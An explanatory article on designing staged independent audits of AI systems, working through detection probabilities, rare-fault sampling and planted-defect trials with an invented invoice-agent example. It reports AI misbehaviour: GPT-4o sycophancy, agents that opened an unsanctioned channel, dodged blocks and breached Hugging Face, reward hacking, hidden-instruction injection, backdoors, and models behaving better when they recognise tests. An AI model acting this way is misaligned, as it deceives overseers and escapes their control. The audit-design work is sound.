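# Staged independent audits of deployed AI systems and how often they find hidden defects

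## What staged audits are and what their detection rate means

An audit of an AI system is a bounded examination by people or tools outside the team that built it, and it ends in reported findings. Staged audits repeat this examination at set points while the system is deployed, often with a different auditor each time, so that later audits might catch what earlier ones missed. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some faults of AI agents (AI systems that take actions with software tools under little supervision) may appear only in real use, so testing before release is not enough.

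### One agent, three audits

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an AI agent to process supplier invoices. The agent checks each invoice against the purchase order and delivery note, then either pays it or holds it for a person to review. Its one fault is that it loses its notes when a job resumes after sitting idle for more than an hour. Those notes may include a record that it has already paid the invoice, so it sometimes pays twice. It handles uninterrupted jobs correctly. One outside firm audits the agent before release, a second after three months, and a third after a year.

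The case is invented, but a real agent had a similar fault. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shipped a change to its coding agent Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, and users found the agent forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change got past several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of software test and the company's own daily use of the product. Its engineers then took more than a week to identify the cause.

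The fault in the invoice agent is a *latent defect*, meaning that it is present in a deployed system and nobody responsible for the system has noticed it. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that one audit finds and reports a given defect that is present. If the first firm's methods would find the idle-job fault six times in ten, then p = 0.6 and the *miss rate*, 1 − p, is 0.4. The *escape probability* is the chance that every audit in the series misses the defect. For three audits with p = 0.6 and statistically independent misses, it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. The *audit interval* is the time between consecutive audits, which here is three months and then nine.

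Auditors also sometimes report defects that are not there, and the chance that an audit does this is its *false-alarm rate*. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes repeated audits of AI-written command-line programs, including the text-search tool grep. One audit wrongly concluded that grep should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative limit as "unlimited". The resulting change broke a working feature, and the next audit led to the change being reversed. Auditors can easily get a high detection rate by flagging everything, so Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, want them to publish both rates or neither.

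The probability of detecting a defect depends on the defect and on how the auditor looks for it, which in turn depends heavily on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines *black-box access* as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. *White-box access* also lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activations, and train the model further. A black-box auditor of the invoice agent can submit invoices and read the decisions, but will encounter the fault only if they happen to leave a job alone for an hour. White-box access to the model might not help either, because the fault is in the ordinary program code that stores the agent's notes. The paper treats access to source code, documentation and internal test results as a separate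 category, called "outside-the-box".

The Claude Code fault shows how much detection depends on the method. Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change with all the relevant code available. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer model, Opus 4.7, but not when it used Opus 4.6. One run per model is too few to measure a rate, but a designer who had used a single p for "code review" would have had the wrong value for at least one of the models.

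### Two senses of independence

Audit regimes usually call for independent auditors, but "independent" has two meanings, and in practice an auditor can meet one without the other. *Organisational independence*, the sense lawyers use, is freedom from the control, pay and interests of the audited company. A California law of September 2026, as summarised in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, bars auditors whose financial, business or employment interests could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work.

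The mistakes in two audits are *statistically independent* when a miss in one makes a miss in the other neither more nor less likely. The 6.4% figure above depends on this independence.

Suppose the second and third firms that audit the invoice agent have different owners, no stake in the company and no dealings with each other. Both test the agent with the same public set of 500 sample jobs, all of which finish within two minutes. No job sits idle, so both firms miss the fault, as would any other firm using the same set. This is a *shared miss*, a defect that several audits overlook for the same reason. If each audit finds 60% of all defects and the misses are unrelated, a defect gets past both audits 16% of the time. If both audits always miss the same defects, the second finds nothing new and a defect gets past both 40% of the time.

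Shared technology can have the same effect as a shared test set. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider an AI purchasing agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's note and therefore fails to raise an exception. An auditor may use a second AI agent to repeat the check, but if it runs on the same family of models, it will tend to be misled by the instruction too. In their calculation, an outside firm that audits with the agent's own model family finds 8.9% of the faults of this type that the agent missed. The company's own audit team, using unrelated technology and tamper-proof records, finds 51.6%. These figures rest on assumed inputs, chiefly that nine tenths of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's own, so they don't measure how real audits perform. They do show that changing who pays the auditor is separate from changing the audit method, and that the first change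 can help very little without the second.

Sharing no components is not enough for statistical independence either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared twenty-seven versions of a program, all written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee explained this by noting that some inputs are hard for everybody. Idle jobs may be like that, because few testers think of waiting.

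Organisational independence still matters, because the detection probability is the chance that an audit both finds and reports a defect. If an auditor finds the double payments but keeps quiet to keep the client, the public is no better informed than if the auditor had missed them.

### What a "pass" can mean

The first firm passes the invoice agent. That result alone may not show whether the defect was present, whether this audit could have found it, or whether the system has changed since.

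A system may pass an audit correctly because the fault had not yet arrived. It may also pass because the fault was present but had no effect at the time. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case at Anthropic. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a problem with how Claude picked its next word on one type of chip. The workaround happened to mask a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. In late August 2025, the engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause, and some outputs began to go wrong. An auditor who had studied only the outputs in July would have found no sign of the compiler bug.

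In other cases the defect is active but the audit cannot detect it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The checks before release had looked good, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the tests that governed the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because the other results were good. Those results were accurate, but the tests behind them had a detection probability close to zero for this defect, and only the testers' unease gave any sign of it.

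A test that measures the right thing can still miss a fault that appears only in some contexts. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on fifty coding tasks under 121 variations of its standing instructions, running each combination five times. With nothing added to the instructions, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. This rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the work was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the tasks. An auditor who never mentioned Tibet would measure the 19% rate accurately but miss the increase.

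Being audited can change how a model behaves. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment in which researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce kept the tasks fixed and varied who seemed to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average. Still, if a defect disappears whenever the user looks like a tester, repeated audits by people who look like testers would not find it.

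Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes after an audit can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. This can happen even if the defect itself stays the same. Another of Anthropic's 2025 bugs initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine adjustment to the balance of traffic, made for other reasons, then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, which made the bug about twenty times as harmful and as easy to find.

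### How much a clean report should change a belief

A clean report can come from a sound system or a weak audit, so it means little without a stated detection probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a clean report should lower the probability that the system has a hidden defect.

Take a thousand agents like the one in the accounts department, and suppose that past experience gives each a 20% chance of the idle-job fault. About 200 have it. An audit with p = 0.6 and no false alarms catches 120 of these and misses 80. The 800 sound agents all get clean reports as well, which makes 880 clean reports in total, and 80 of them belong to faulty agents. The chance that an agent with a clean report has the fault is 80/880, or about 9%. In general form:

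chance of a defect after a clean report = prior × (1 − p) / [prior × (1 − p) + (1 − prior)]

The audit has cut the risk by a little more than half. The table gives the result for other detection probabilities, with the same 20% prior and no false alarms. Its last column holds only if the two audits' misses are unrelated.

| Detection probability p | Chance of a defect after one clean audit | After two clean audits |
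|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 16.8% |
| 0.3 | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.6 | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.2% |

At p = 0.1, a clean report is nearly worthless, and a second one adds little. If the second audit repeats the first one's tests and misses whatever the first missed, the last column becomes the same as the middle one. A weak method can still miss a defect after many independent attempts. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) calculates that the probability of a defect escaping twenty independent readings is 36% at p = 0.05 and 98% at p = 0.001.

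False alarms make clean reports slightly less reliable and reports of a defect much less reliable. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a clean report from the audit with p = 0.6 leaves a 10% chance of the fault instead of 9%. The audit now flags 120 faulty agents and 80 sound ones, so two in five of its alarms are wrong.

Auditors need this calculation however large the test is. Suppose an auditor sends 520 prompts and sees nothing go wrong. A fault that appears in one prompt out of a hundred would go unseen only about 0.5% of the time, so the result is strong evidence against a fault that common. A fault that appears in one prompt out of ten thousand would go unseen about 95% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that laboratories should do this calculation before a test, so that they know what a clean result would allow them to claim. It compares present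 practice with early drug approvals, which treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety until disasters such as thalidomide discredited the approach.

The detection rate p has to be measured, usually on *planted defects*, which are faults put into a system on purpose so that auditors can be scored against a known answer. Measured rates vary widely, and some are low. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors fully identified 17.4% of the planted problems after 90 minutes. If the chance of a defect was 20% before an audit with that detection rate, it is still 17% after a clean report.

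### What a designer needs to know

The designer of a staged regime needs to know the detection probability for each type of defect that matters, since an average over all types can conceal one that the audits almost never detect. The designer also needs to know how much a miss by one audit raises the chance of a miss by the next. Without knowing this, the designer can only say that the chance of a defect escaping all three audits of the invoice agent is between 6.4%, if misses are independent, and 40%, if every audit misses the same defects.

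The rate at which new defects arise matters because the system can change between the first firm's audit and the second's. After one clean audit, the chance of the idle-job fault stood at about 9%. If updates over the next three months have a 5% chance of introducing the fault into an agent that lacks it, the chance rises to about 14% by the time the second firm starts work. When a developer changes a system every week, most of the assurance gained from one audit can be lost before the next is due.

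The remaining quantity is the *detection window*, the time from when a defect could first be found to when it causes serious harm. Suppose double payments take five months to add up to a serious loss. If the agent has the fault at release, the audit at three months falls inside the window. If an update introduces the fault in the fourth month instead, the loss becomes serious in the ninth month. The third firm arrives in the twelfth month, too late to prevent the loss even if its detection probability is 1.

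## What must happen for one audit to find a defect

An audit detects a defect only if its tests trigger the faulty behaviour, the auditor recognises that behaviour as a fault, and the auditor reports it to someone who can act on it. The detection probability is the product of the three chances:

p = P(tests trigger the fault) × P(auditor recognises it, once triggered) × P(auditor reports it, once recognised)

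Suppose the first firm to audit the invoice agent runs tests that have a 95% chance of producing at least one double payment. If they do, the firm has a 70% chance of recognizing the second payment as an error. It may miss the error because suppliers sometimes do send two invoices for the same amount. If it recognizes the error, it has a 90% chance of reporting it. It might not report the error because the sum looks too small to mention or the client talks the firm out of it. Then p = 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.60, the value assumed for this firm earlier.

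Better recognition would raise p more than extra testing would. Enough testing to make triggering certain would raise p only to 0.63, while raising recognition from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.77. In any case, p can never exceed the smallest of the three factors.

### Triggering a rare fault

Suppose the faulty behaviour appears with probability q in any one test, and the auditor runs m tests. One test fails to trigger it with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, all m fail to trigger it with probability (1 − q)^m, so

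P(triggered at least once) = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 tests, an audit has about a 26% chance of triggering it with 300 tests and about a 95% chance with 3,000.

The value of q depends on the tests as well as the defect. If one invoice job in 1,000 sits idle for over an hour, an auditor who replays ordinary jobs needs thousands of them, while one who leaves a job idle on purpose may need only one. With the public set of sample jobs from the earlier example, q is zero, so running more tests from that set will not help.

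An auditor has several chances to recognise a fault that appears several times. The product above is correct only if an auditor who overlooks one double payment overlooks them all, perhaps because nobody on the team thinks to compare payments. In that case, the chance of triggering and recognising the fault in 3,000 tests is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%. If the auditor instead has an independent 70% chance of recognising each double payment, the rate of recognised faults is 0.7 in 1,000 tests and the chance is about 88%. The real chance is probably between the two.

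### What a run without failures allows

When no test fails, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate q. Setting the chance of no failures in m tests, (1 − q)^m, equal to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The limit is 1% after 300 tests without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. An agent that handles 100,000 invoices a month could still pay about 100 of them twice after passing all 3,000 tests.

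Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, applied a limit of this kind to real cases. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents involving AI agents as offline tests and ran current models on them. When 15 runs of a rebuilt incident caused no harm, the harm rate could still be as high as about 20%, and 30 harmless runs lowered the limit to about 11%. They used the Wilson interval, a slightly different formula from the rule of three, which gives 20% and 10%. Rerunning the whole set on a new model cost between $0.54 and $47, so an auditor could afford many more runs.

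The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor recognises only 70% of failures, the limit rises to about 4.3/m. The rule also applies only to conditions like those tested, so 3,000 clean jobs with no idle time put no limit on the double-payment rate among jobs with idle time.

Tests are often not independent draws. An auditor may write 30 scenarios and reword each one 100 times to make 3,000 tests. If a fault depends on the scenario and not the wording, those tests count as only 30 independent draws, and a fault present in one scenario out of 1,000 has about a 3% chance of appearing. Repeated runs on one server or software version have the same weakness when the fault depends on either. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model makes a similar correction for whole audits when the auditors share technology.

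Auditors who adapt their tests to earlier results break the assumption in a more useful way. Their chance of finding a defect can rise as they test, so the formula may understate what they will find. But if they find no defects, that does not set a simple upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

### How many random checks to make

A designer can also use the formula to find how many checks a chosen detection probability requires. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, do this for a proposed audit of AI companies' research staff. Auditors would pick a piece of research, much of it perhaps written by AI, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI to answer. These audits test whether the staff understand the work. They do not test the AI system, which could have a hidden fault even if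 the team explained it perfectly. However, the same arithmetic applies to any random check.

| Share of items that would fail a check | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of a company's work would fail a check, 17 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 checks when a twentieth of the work would fail. Bodkin and colleagues assume that auditors choose items at random and that failures are independent. They recommend looking for warning signs when the failure rate is low, because random checking becomes expensive.

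The table counts items that would fail a check, which may be fewer than the defective items. If a quarter of the work has a serious gap in understanding but examiners catch only 70% of such gaps, the failure rate is 17.5%, and a 99% chance of finding at least one gap takes 24 checks instead of 17.

### The cost of finding the rarest behaviour

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, is a hard case for this arithmetic. AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September 2026 researchers reproduced four behaviours behind the breach, using publicly available models in a simulated setting. They did this by hand first, then with an automated audit built on Petri, an open-source tool. Petri uses three AI models. The auditor invents a situation and simulates everyone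 and everything in it, the target is the model being tested, and the judge scores the transcript.

The auditor model received only a general description of each behaviour, and with enough computing power it elicited behaviours similar to those in the incident. The computing power it needed differed greatly between the four behaviours. Attempts to cheat on the task appeared in nearly every run, while rarer behaviours took many tries to elicit. The researchers measured the computing power needed to elicit a behaviour with 80% probability. For one of the four, letting the auditor learn from its failed tries reduced this by a factor of 2.2.

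Under this formula, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once needs 3 independent attempts if it has a 50% rate, 16 at a 10% rate and 161 at a 1% rate. If an audit had to find all three behaviours, the rarest would take about nine tenths of the attempts. These rates are illustrative, but an auditor with a fixed number of attempts could find the common behaviours and miss the rare one that completes a dangerous sequence.

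The researchers already knew which behaviours to look for, so their success is weak evidence that an audit before July would have found them. They concluded that current alignment tests do not cover most of these behaviours, and would probably have missed them even if they did, because the testing takes so much skilled labour.

### How test conditions change the result

The auditor's briefing can change how often a behaviour appears. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri audits of AI coding agents and varied the background material they gave the auditor model. The judges scored reward hacking from 1 to 10. Reward hacking here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. For one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related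 benchmark. For another pairing, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor had a real codebase to draw on.

Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract, without any records, reproduced most of the rise. A clearer idea of what to look for may have helped more than evidence about the particular model. The drop is harder to interpret. Auditors use real codebases to make tests more realistic, so the lower score could mean that the model cheats less in realistic work or that the auditor became worse at provoking cheating. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied, so a designer can't apply a standard correction.

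The formula also shows how much less likely an auditor can be to trigger a fault when a model behaves better in tests it recognises. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 ordinary jobs, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves properly in those. It then misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 tests, and the probability that 3,000 tests trigger the fault falls from 95% to 26%.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts from a collection of 746 came from tests or from real conversations and coding sessions. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested,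 or may not act differently if it concludes that it is.

Evidence on whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of model safety in chat and robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely on hazardous tasks in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This does not show that suspicion caused the difference, because the tasks that look most like tests may also be the ones where the danger is most obvious. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but then carried out the hazardous instruction. Overall, *SayDo* found that suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically.

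Other studies also disagree. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance between settings they took to be observed and unobserved. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments on open-weight reasoning models in which stated awareness of a test had little effect, and others in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions. It also describes models that scored as safer after further training on documents about how evaluations work, although they never mentioned being tested. An auditor who finds no suspicion of a test in a model's reasoning therefore can't rule out that the model behaves differently when tested.

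### Recognising and reporting what the tests trigger

After a fault appears, the auditor still has to notice it. Slater and colleagues had three AI judges score each transcript, and the judges agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In one run, the auditor model wrote its commands as plain text instead of executing them, so no audit took place. The run still received the lowest possible score for bad behaviour, so a designer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the audit had worked and found nothing wrong.

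Wang and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using program code to inspect the state of the simulated system after each run, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done. For the invoice agent, the code checks the bank ledger instead of the agent's report of its payments. They also run a matched control, a copy of the test without the suspected cause. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs of the rebuilt incidents and in at most 1% of the controls, so the suspected causes account for most of the failures.

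Before relying on a clean result, they check that the test can detect harm. A script, or a model told to behave recklessly, tries to cause the harm, and the checking code must register it. An auditor could do the same by deliberately making the invoice agent pay twice. Planted-defect trials apply this kind of check to the whole audit.

A finding can still stop with the person who made it. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that people at OpenAI first noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in May 2026. The company blocked the access the agents were using, but they found other ways through. In early July their traffic caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI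 later said that the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response." This was internal monitoring, but an audit finding can get lost in the same way.

### Scope, access and time

The outside investigation of the breach shows how the terms of an audit affect its chance of finding a defect. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, investigate. METR took no payment, which removed one reason to soften a report, and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July (METR, 2026). According to Redwood Research, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the planned repairs. The agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, so a fault that appeared only in the earlier training runs had almost no chance of being in the data. A limited scope can also reduce reporting,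 because an auditor who notices something outside the agreed questions may have nowhere to report it.

Within those limits the access was good. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts and high usage limits for the models they used to analyse them. Transcripts of an agent's reasoning can help an auditor recognise a fault that looks harmless from the outside. In other audits, access to the system itself also helps an auditor trigger a defect. An auditor who can read the invoice agent's code, for example, may see that idle time matters and test for it directly. But access usually comes with confidentiality terms, which can restrict what auditors report. Bodkin and colleagues propose keeping audit reports as confidential as the work they cover, while allowing a redacted version for a wider audience.

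Time was much more limited. The researchers had only a few days in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, and they used AI models to help read the material. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called this AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. Using AI models let a few people cover so much material, but it also made their recognition of defects less reliable.

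More time or computing also allows more attempts, though the gain can be smaller than the formula suggests. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI auditor solved a case with a planted defect 13% of the time, and 42% of the time when the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings. By the formula, just four independent attempts at 13% each would have about a 43% chance of at least one success. The copies may have made similar mistakes, or the combining step may have discarded some correct answers.

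### Writing down what counts as a detection

The designer should settle what counts as a detection before the audit starts. Otherwise the auditor and the client can argue afterwards over whether an odd result was a fault, and nobody can calculate a detection rate that means the same thing from one audit to the next. For the double payments, the plan might look like this:

| Item | Entry in the audit plan |
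|---|---|
| Defect type | The agent pays the same invoice more than once |
| Severity | Serious if any duplicate exceeds £1,000, or if duplicates exceed 1 in 1,000 invoices; otherwise minor |
| Required evidence | Two payments for one invoice number in the bank ledger, repeated in a new run and absent from a matched run without the idle hour |
| Who must be told | The head of accounts within one working day; the finance director and the board's audit committee in the written report |

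Requiring a repeat run as evidence of a defect reduces false alarms, but an auditor who sees a rare fault once may not be able to reproduce it. The plan can let the auditor report a single occurrence as unconfirmed, so that the client learns of it and a later auditor can follow it up. If AI judges score the results, the plan should also define the score that counts as a failure and what happens when the judges disagree.

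The audit report should go to someone with the authority to stop or restrict the system. Bodkin and colleagues would let the audited staff correct a draft, then send the final report to their managers, the company's leadership and those responsible for governance, who might include a regulator. A failed audit would pause any release that depends on the audited work.

They also set the grades in advance as pass, conditional pass and failure. A separate status, "Unable to Assess", applies if the audit meeting does not happen in time. An audit of an AI system needs a similar category for broken tests and for tests the model may have recognised as tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

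## How to measure the share of defects an audit misses

The miss rate of 0.4 for the invoice agent's first auditor was an assumption. A designer can estimate a real miss rate by planting defects and counting how many the auditors find, by comparing two audits of the same system, or by waiting to see which defects are found later. The total number of defects to find is known only when they are planted. The other two methods use real defects, so they must allow for those that nobody has found.

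### Trials with planted defects

Suppose a regulator wants to test an audit firm on agents that process invoices. The regulator's engineers make 240 copies of an agent, put a fault into 60 of them and leave the other 180 unchanged. The auditors then examine the copies in random order.

In non-destructive testing, engineers look for cracks in metal parts without cutting them open. The US Department of Defense's handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) explains how to measure how well such inspections work. When inspectors report only a hit or a miss, it recommends testing them on at least 60 flawed sites and at least three times as many unflawed ones. One part can contain several sites, as long as knowing whether one is flawed gives no clue about the others. An AI trial could save effort in the same way by testing several unrelated functions of one agent.

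The clean copies stop auditors from scoring well by guessing, and they show how often the auditors raise false alarms. The handbook recommends at least 100 clean sites if the false-alarm rate has to be below 1%, but that is too few to show this. By the rule of three, 100 clean sites without a false alarm only show that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean sites without a false alarm.

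False alarms matter more in practice than a trial may suggest. In one of the handbook's examples, 30 parts in 10,000 are defective, and an inspection finds 90% of the defective parts and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It raises 1,024 alarms, of which 27 are real. In a trial where half the parts were defective, 90% of the same inspection's alarms would be real.

Clean copies pose an extra difficulty in AI trials because nobody can certify that an unmodified agent has no faults of its own. When an auditor reports a defect in a clean copy, someone has to check the report before scoring it as a false alarm, since the auditor may have found a real latent defect.

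The trial also has to be blind. In the Department of Defense's trials of one inspection method, inspectors know which way any cracks would run, but not whether a particular specimen has one or where it is. The invoice auditors could know that they are looking for payment errors without knowing about idle jobs. They also should not know how many copies are faulty. An auditor who knows that every copy has exactly one fault will keep looking until they find it and then stop, which they would not do with a real client's system.

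Knowing about a fault in advance can make it much easier to remove. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in language models of five sizes. Training that used the known trigger removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples, while general safety training without the trigger left it in place at four of the five sizes. The experiment measured only removal, but an auditor who knows the trigger would have a similar advantage in detecting the backdoor.

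For the same reason, auditors should not see the same planted defects twice, though they can practise on a small separate set. The Department of Defense also rules out testing only the best inspector, and wants several chosen at random from everyone qualified. The inspectors should follow their normal procedure, and a later change to that procedure calls for a new trial. In an AI audit, switching to a different AI model as a reviewer would count as such a change. Anthropic's rerun of its code reviewer on the Claude Code bug showed how much switching models can matter.

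The planted defects should range from easy to hard, because a defect that auditors always find or always miss is little help in comparing audits. The Department of Defense expects inspectors in an ultrasonic trial to miss about a third of the flaws. It also notes that trials tend to contain too many large flaws, because small ones are hard to make. AI trials may have the same bias, since blatant defects are easier to plant than subtle ones.

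The trial should include several types of defect and score each separately. Suppose that of the 60 faulty copies, 20 pay in the wrong currency, 20 obey instructions hidden in invoices and 20 lose their notes when idle. The auditors find all 20 of the first type, 16 of the second and none of the third. Their overall detection rate is 60%, which doesn't match their rate for any single type.

Before the trial, the designer should also decide what a report must contain to count as a hit. "The agent seems unreliable after breaks" might earn partial credit for the idle-job fault, while "the agent seems unreliable" should earn none. Two reports of the same fault count as one hit. Scorers should not know which auditor wrote each report.

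A trial with planted defects will underestimate the share an audit misses if those defects are easier to find than real ones. In 1972, the software researcher Mills proposed planting defects in programs. According to Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, later critics argued that such defects were much easier to find than real ones. If auditors find 75% of planted defects but only 50% of real ones, the estimated miss rate will be 25% when the true rate is 50%.

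One remedy is to reinsert real faults that have already been corrected. In the inspection experiments that Briand and colleagues analysed, the experimenters had put mistakes from each document's development back into it. An AI company could do the same with bugs it has already fixed, but the set will leave out the bugs that are hardest to find, because somebody has already found every bug in it.

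### How many planted defects are enough

Suppose the auditors find all 29 planted defects of one type. If their chance of detecting each defect were 0.9, the probability of this result would be 0.9^29, or about 0.047. If their chance were lower, the result would be even less likely. Because 0.047 is below 0.05, the trial supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that they find at least 90% of such defects. Finding 28 of 28 would not be enough, because 0.9^28 is about 0.052.

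If the auditors miss one defect, they need a longer trial to support the same claim. With a detection probability of 0.9, the chance of at most one miss in n trials is

0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1)

The first term is the chance of no misses and the second is the chance of exactly one. The sum is about 0.052 for 45 trials and 0.048 for 46, so 46 is the smallest number of trials that brings it below 0.05. The table gives the same calculation for other claims, all with 95% confidence.

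| Claim about detection probability | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The designer has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose the auditors miss one of the first 29 defects and the designer then extends the test to 46 defects to give them a second chance. With this extension, auditors with a detection probability of exactly 0.9 would pass 7.2% of the time instead of 4.7%, so the designer could no longer claim 95% confidence.

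Good auditors will often fail such a trial. Auditors who find 95% of defects have only a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29. A failed trial has not shown a detection probability of 90%, but the true value may still be higher.

Each of the 29 trials also has to use a different defect. If 29 auditors all look at one defect, the results show how consistently auditors find that defect, but little about how often they find others. The Department of Defense illustrates this with a barrel of red and green apples. If five inspectors agree that one apple is red, they know no more about the share of red apples in the barrel than the first inspector did.

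### Detection curves and the "size" of an AI defect

The 29-trial rule gives one figure for a whole group of defects, even if some are much harder to find than others. Inspectors of metal parts find long cracks more often than short ones. The Department of Defense therefore records the length of each crack and whether the inspector found it, then fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The aim is to learn how large a crack the inspection can miss, which matters more for safety than the smallest crack it can find. One common form of the curve for a crack of length a is

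POD(a) = e^(b₀ + b₁a) / (1 + e^(b₀ + b₁a))

POD stands for probability of detection. Software calculates the values of b₀ and b₁ that make the observed hits and misses most probable. If b₀ is −4 and b₁ is 40 per inch, inspectors find half of all cracks 0.1 inches long and 90% of those about 0.155 inches long.

Engineers call the length found 90% of the time a90. A trial can only estimate a90, so they also calculate a larger length, a90/95, using a method that gives a value above the true a90 in 95% of such trials. This larger length is a common design criterion, and aircraft engineers can use it to schedule inspections. *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) describes the statistical procedure for hit-or-miss results.

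The answer depends partly on which curve is used. For one set of results in the handbook, a90/95 is 0.197 inches if the curve uses crack length and 0.211 inches if it uses the logarithm of length. The Department of Defense warns against trying several curves and reporting the most favorable result.

An AI defect has no length, so a designer who wants such a curve needs another measure of size. The handbook requires that the measure be unambiguous and that defects of similar size give similar inspection results. It mentions corrosion as a case where even metal inspectors have trouble meeting this requirement. Several measures might work for AI systems, but each has a weakness.

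| Possible measure of size | Weakness |
|---|---|
| How often the fault appears in ordinary use | A well-aimed test can find one rare fault at once and miss another that is just as rare |
| How much harm each failure does | A very harmful failure may also be very rare |
| How many conditions must occur together to trigger the fault | Testers may never try even a single condition, such as a mention of Tibet |
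| How many training examples it took to plant the fault | Nobody knows the equivalent number for a natural fault |

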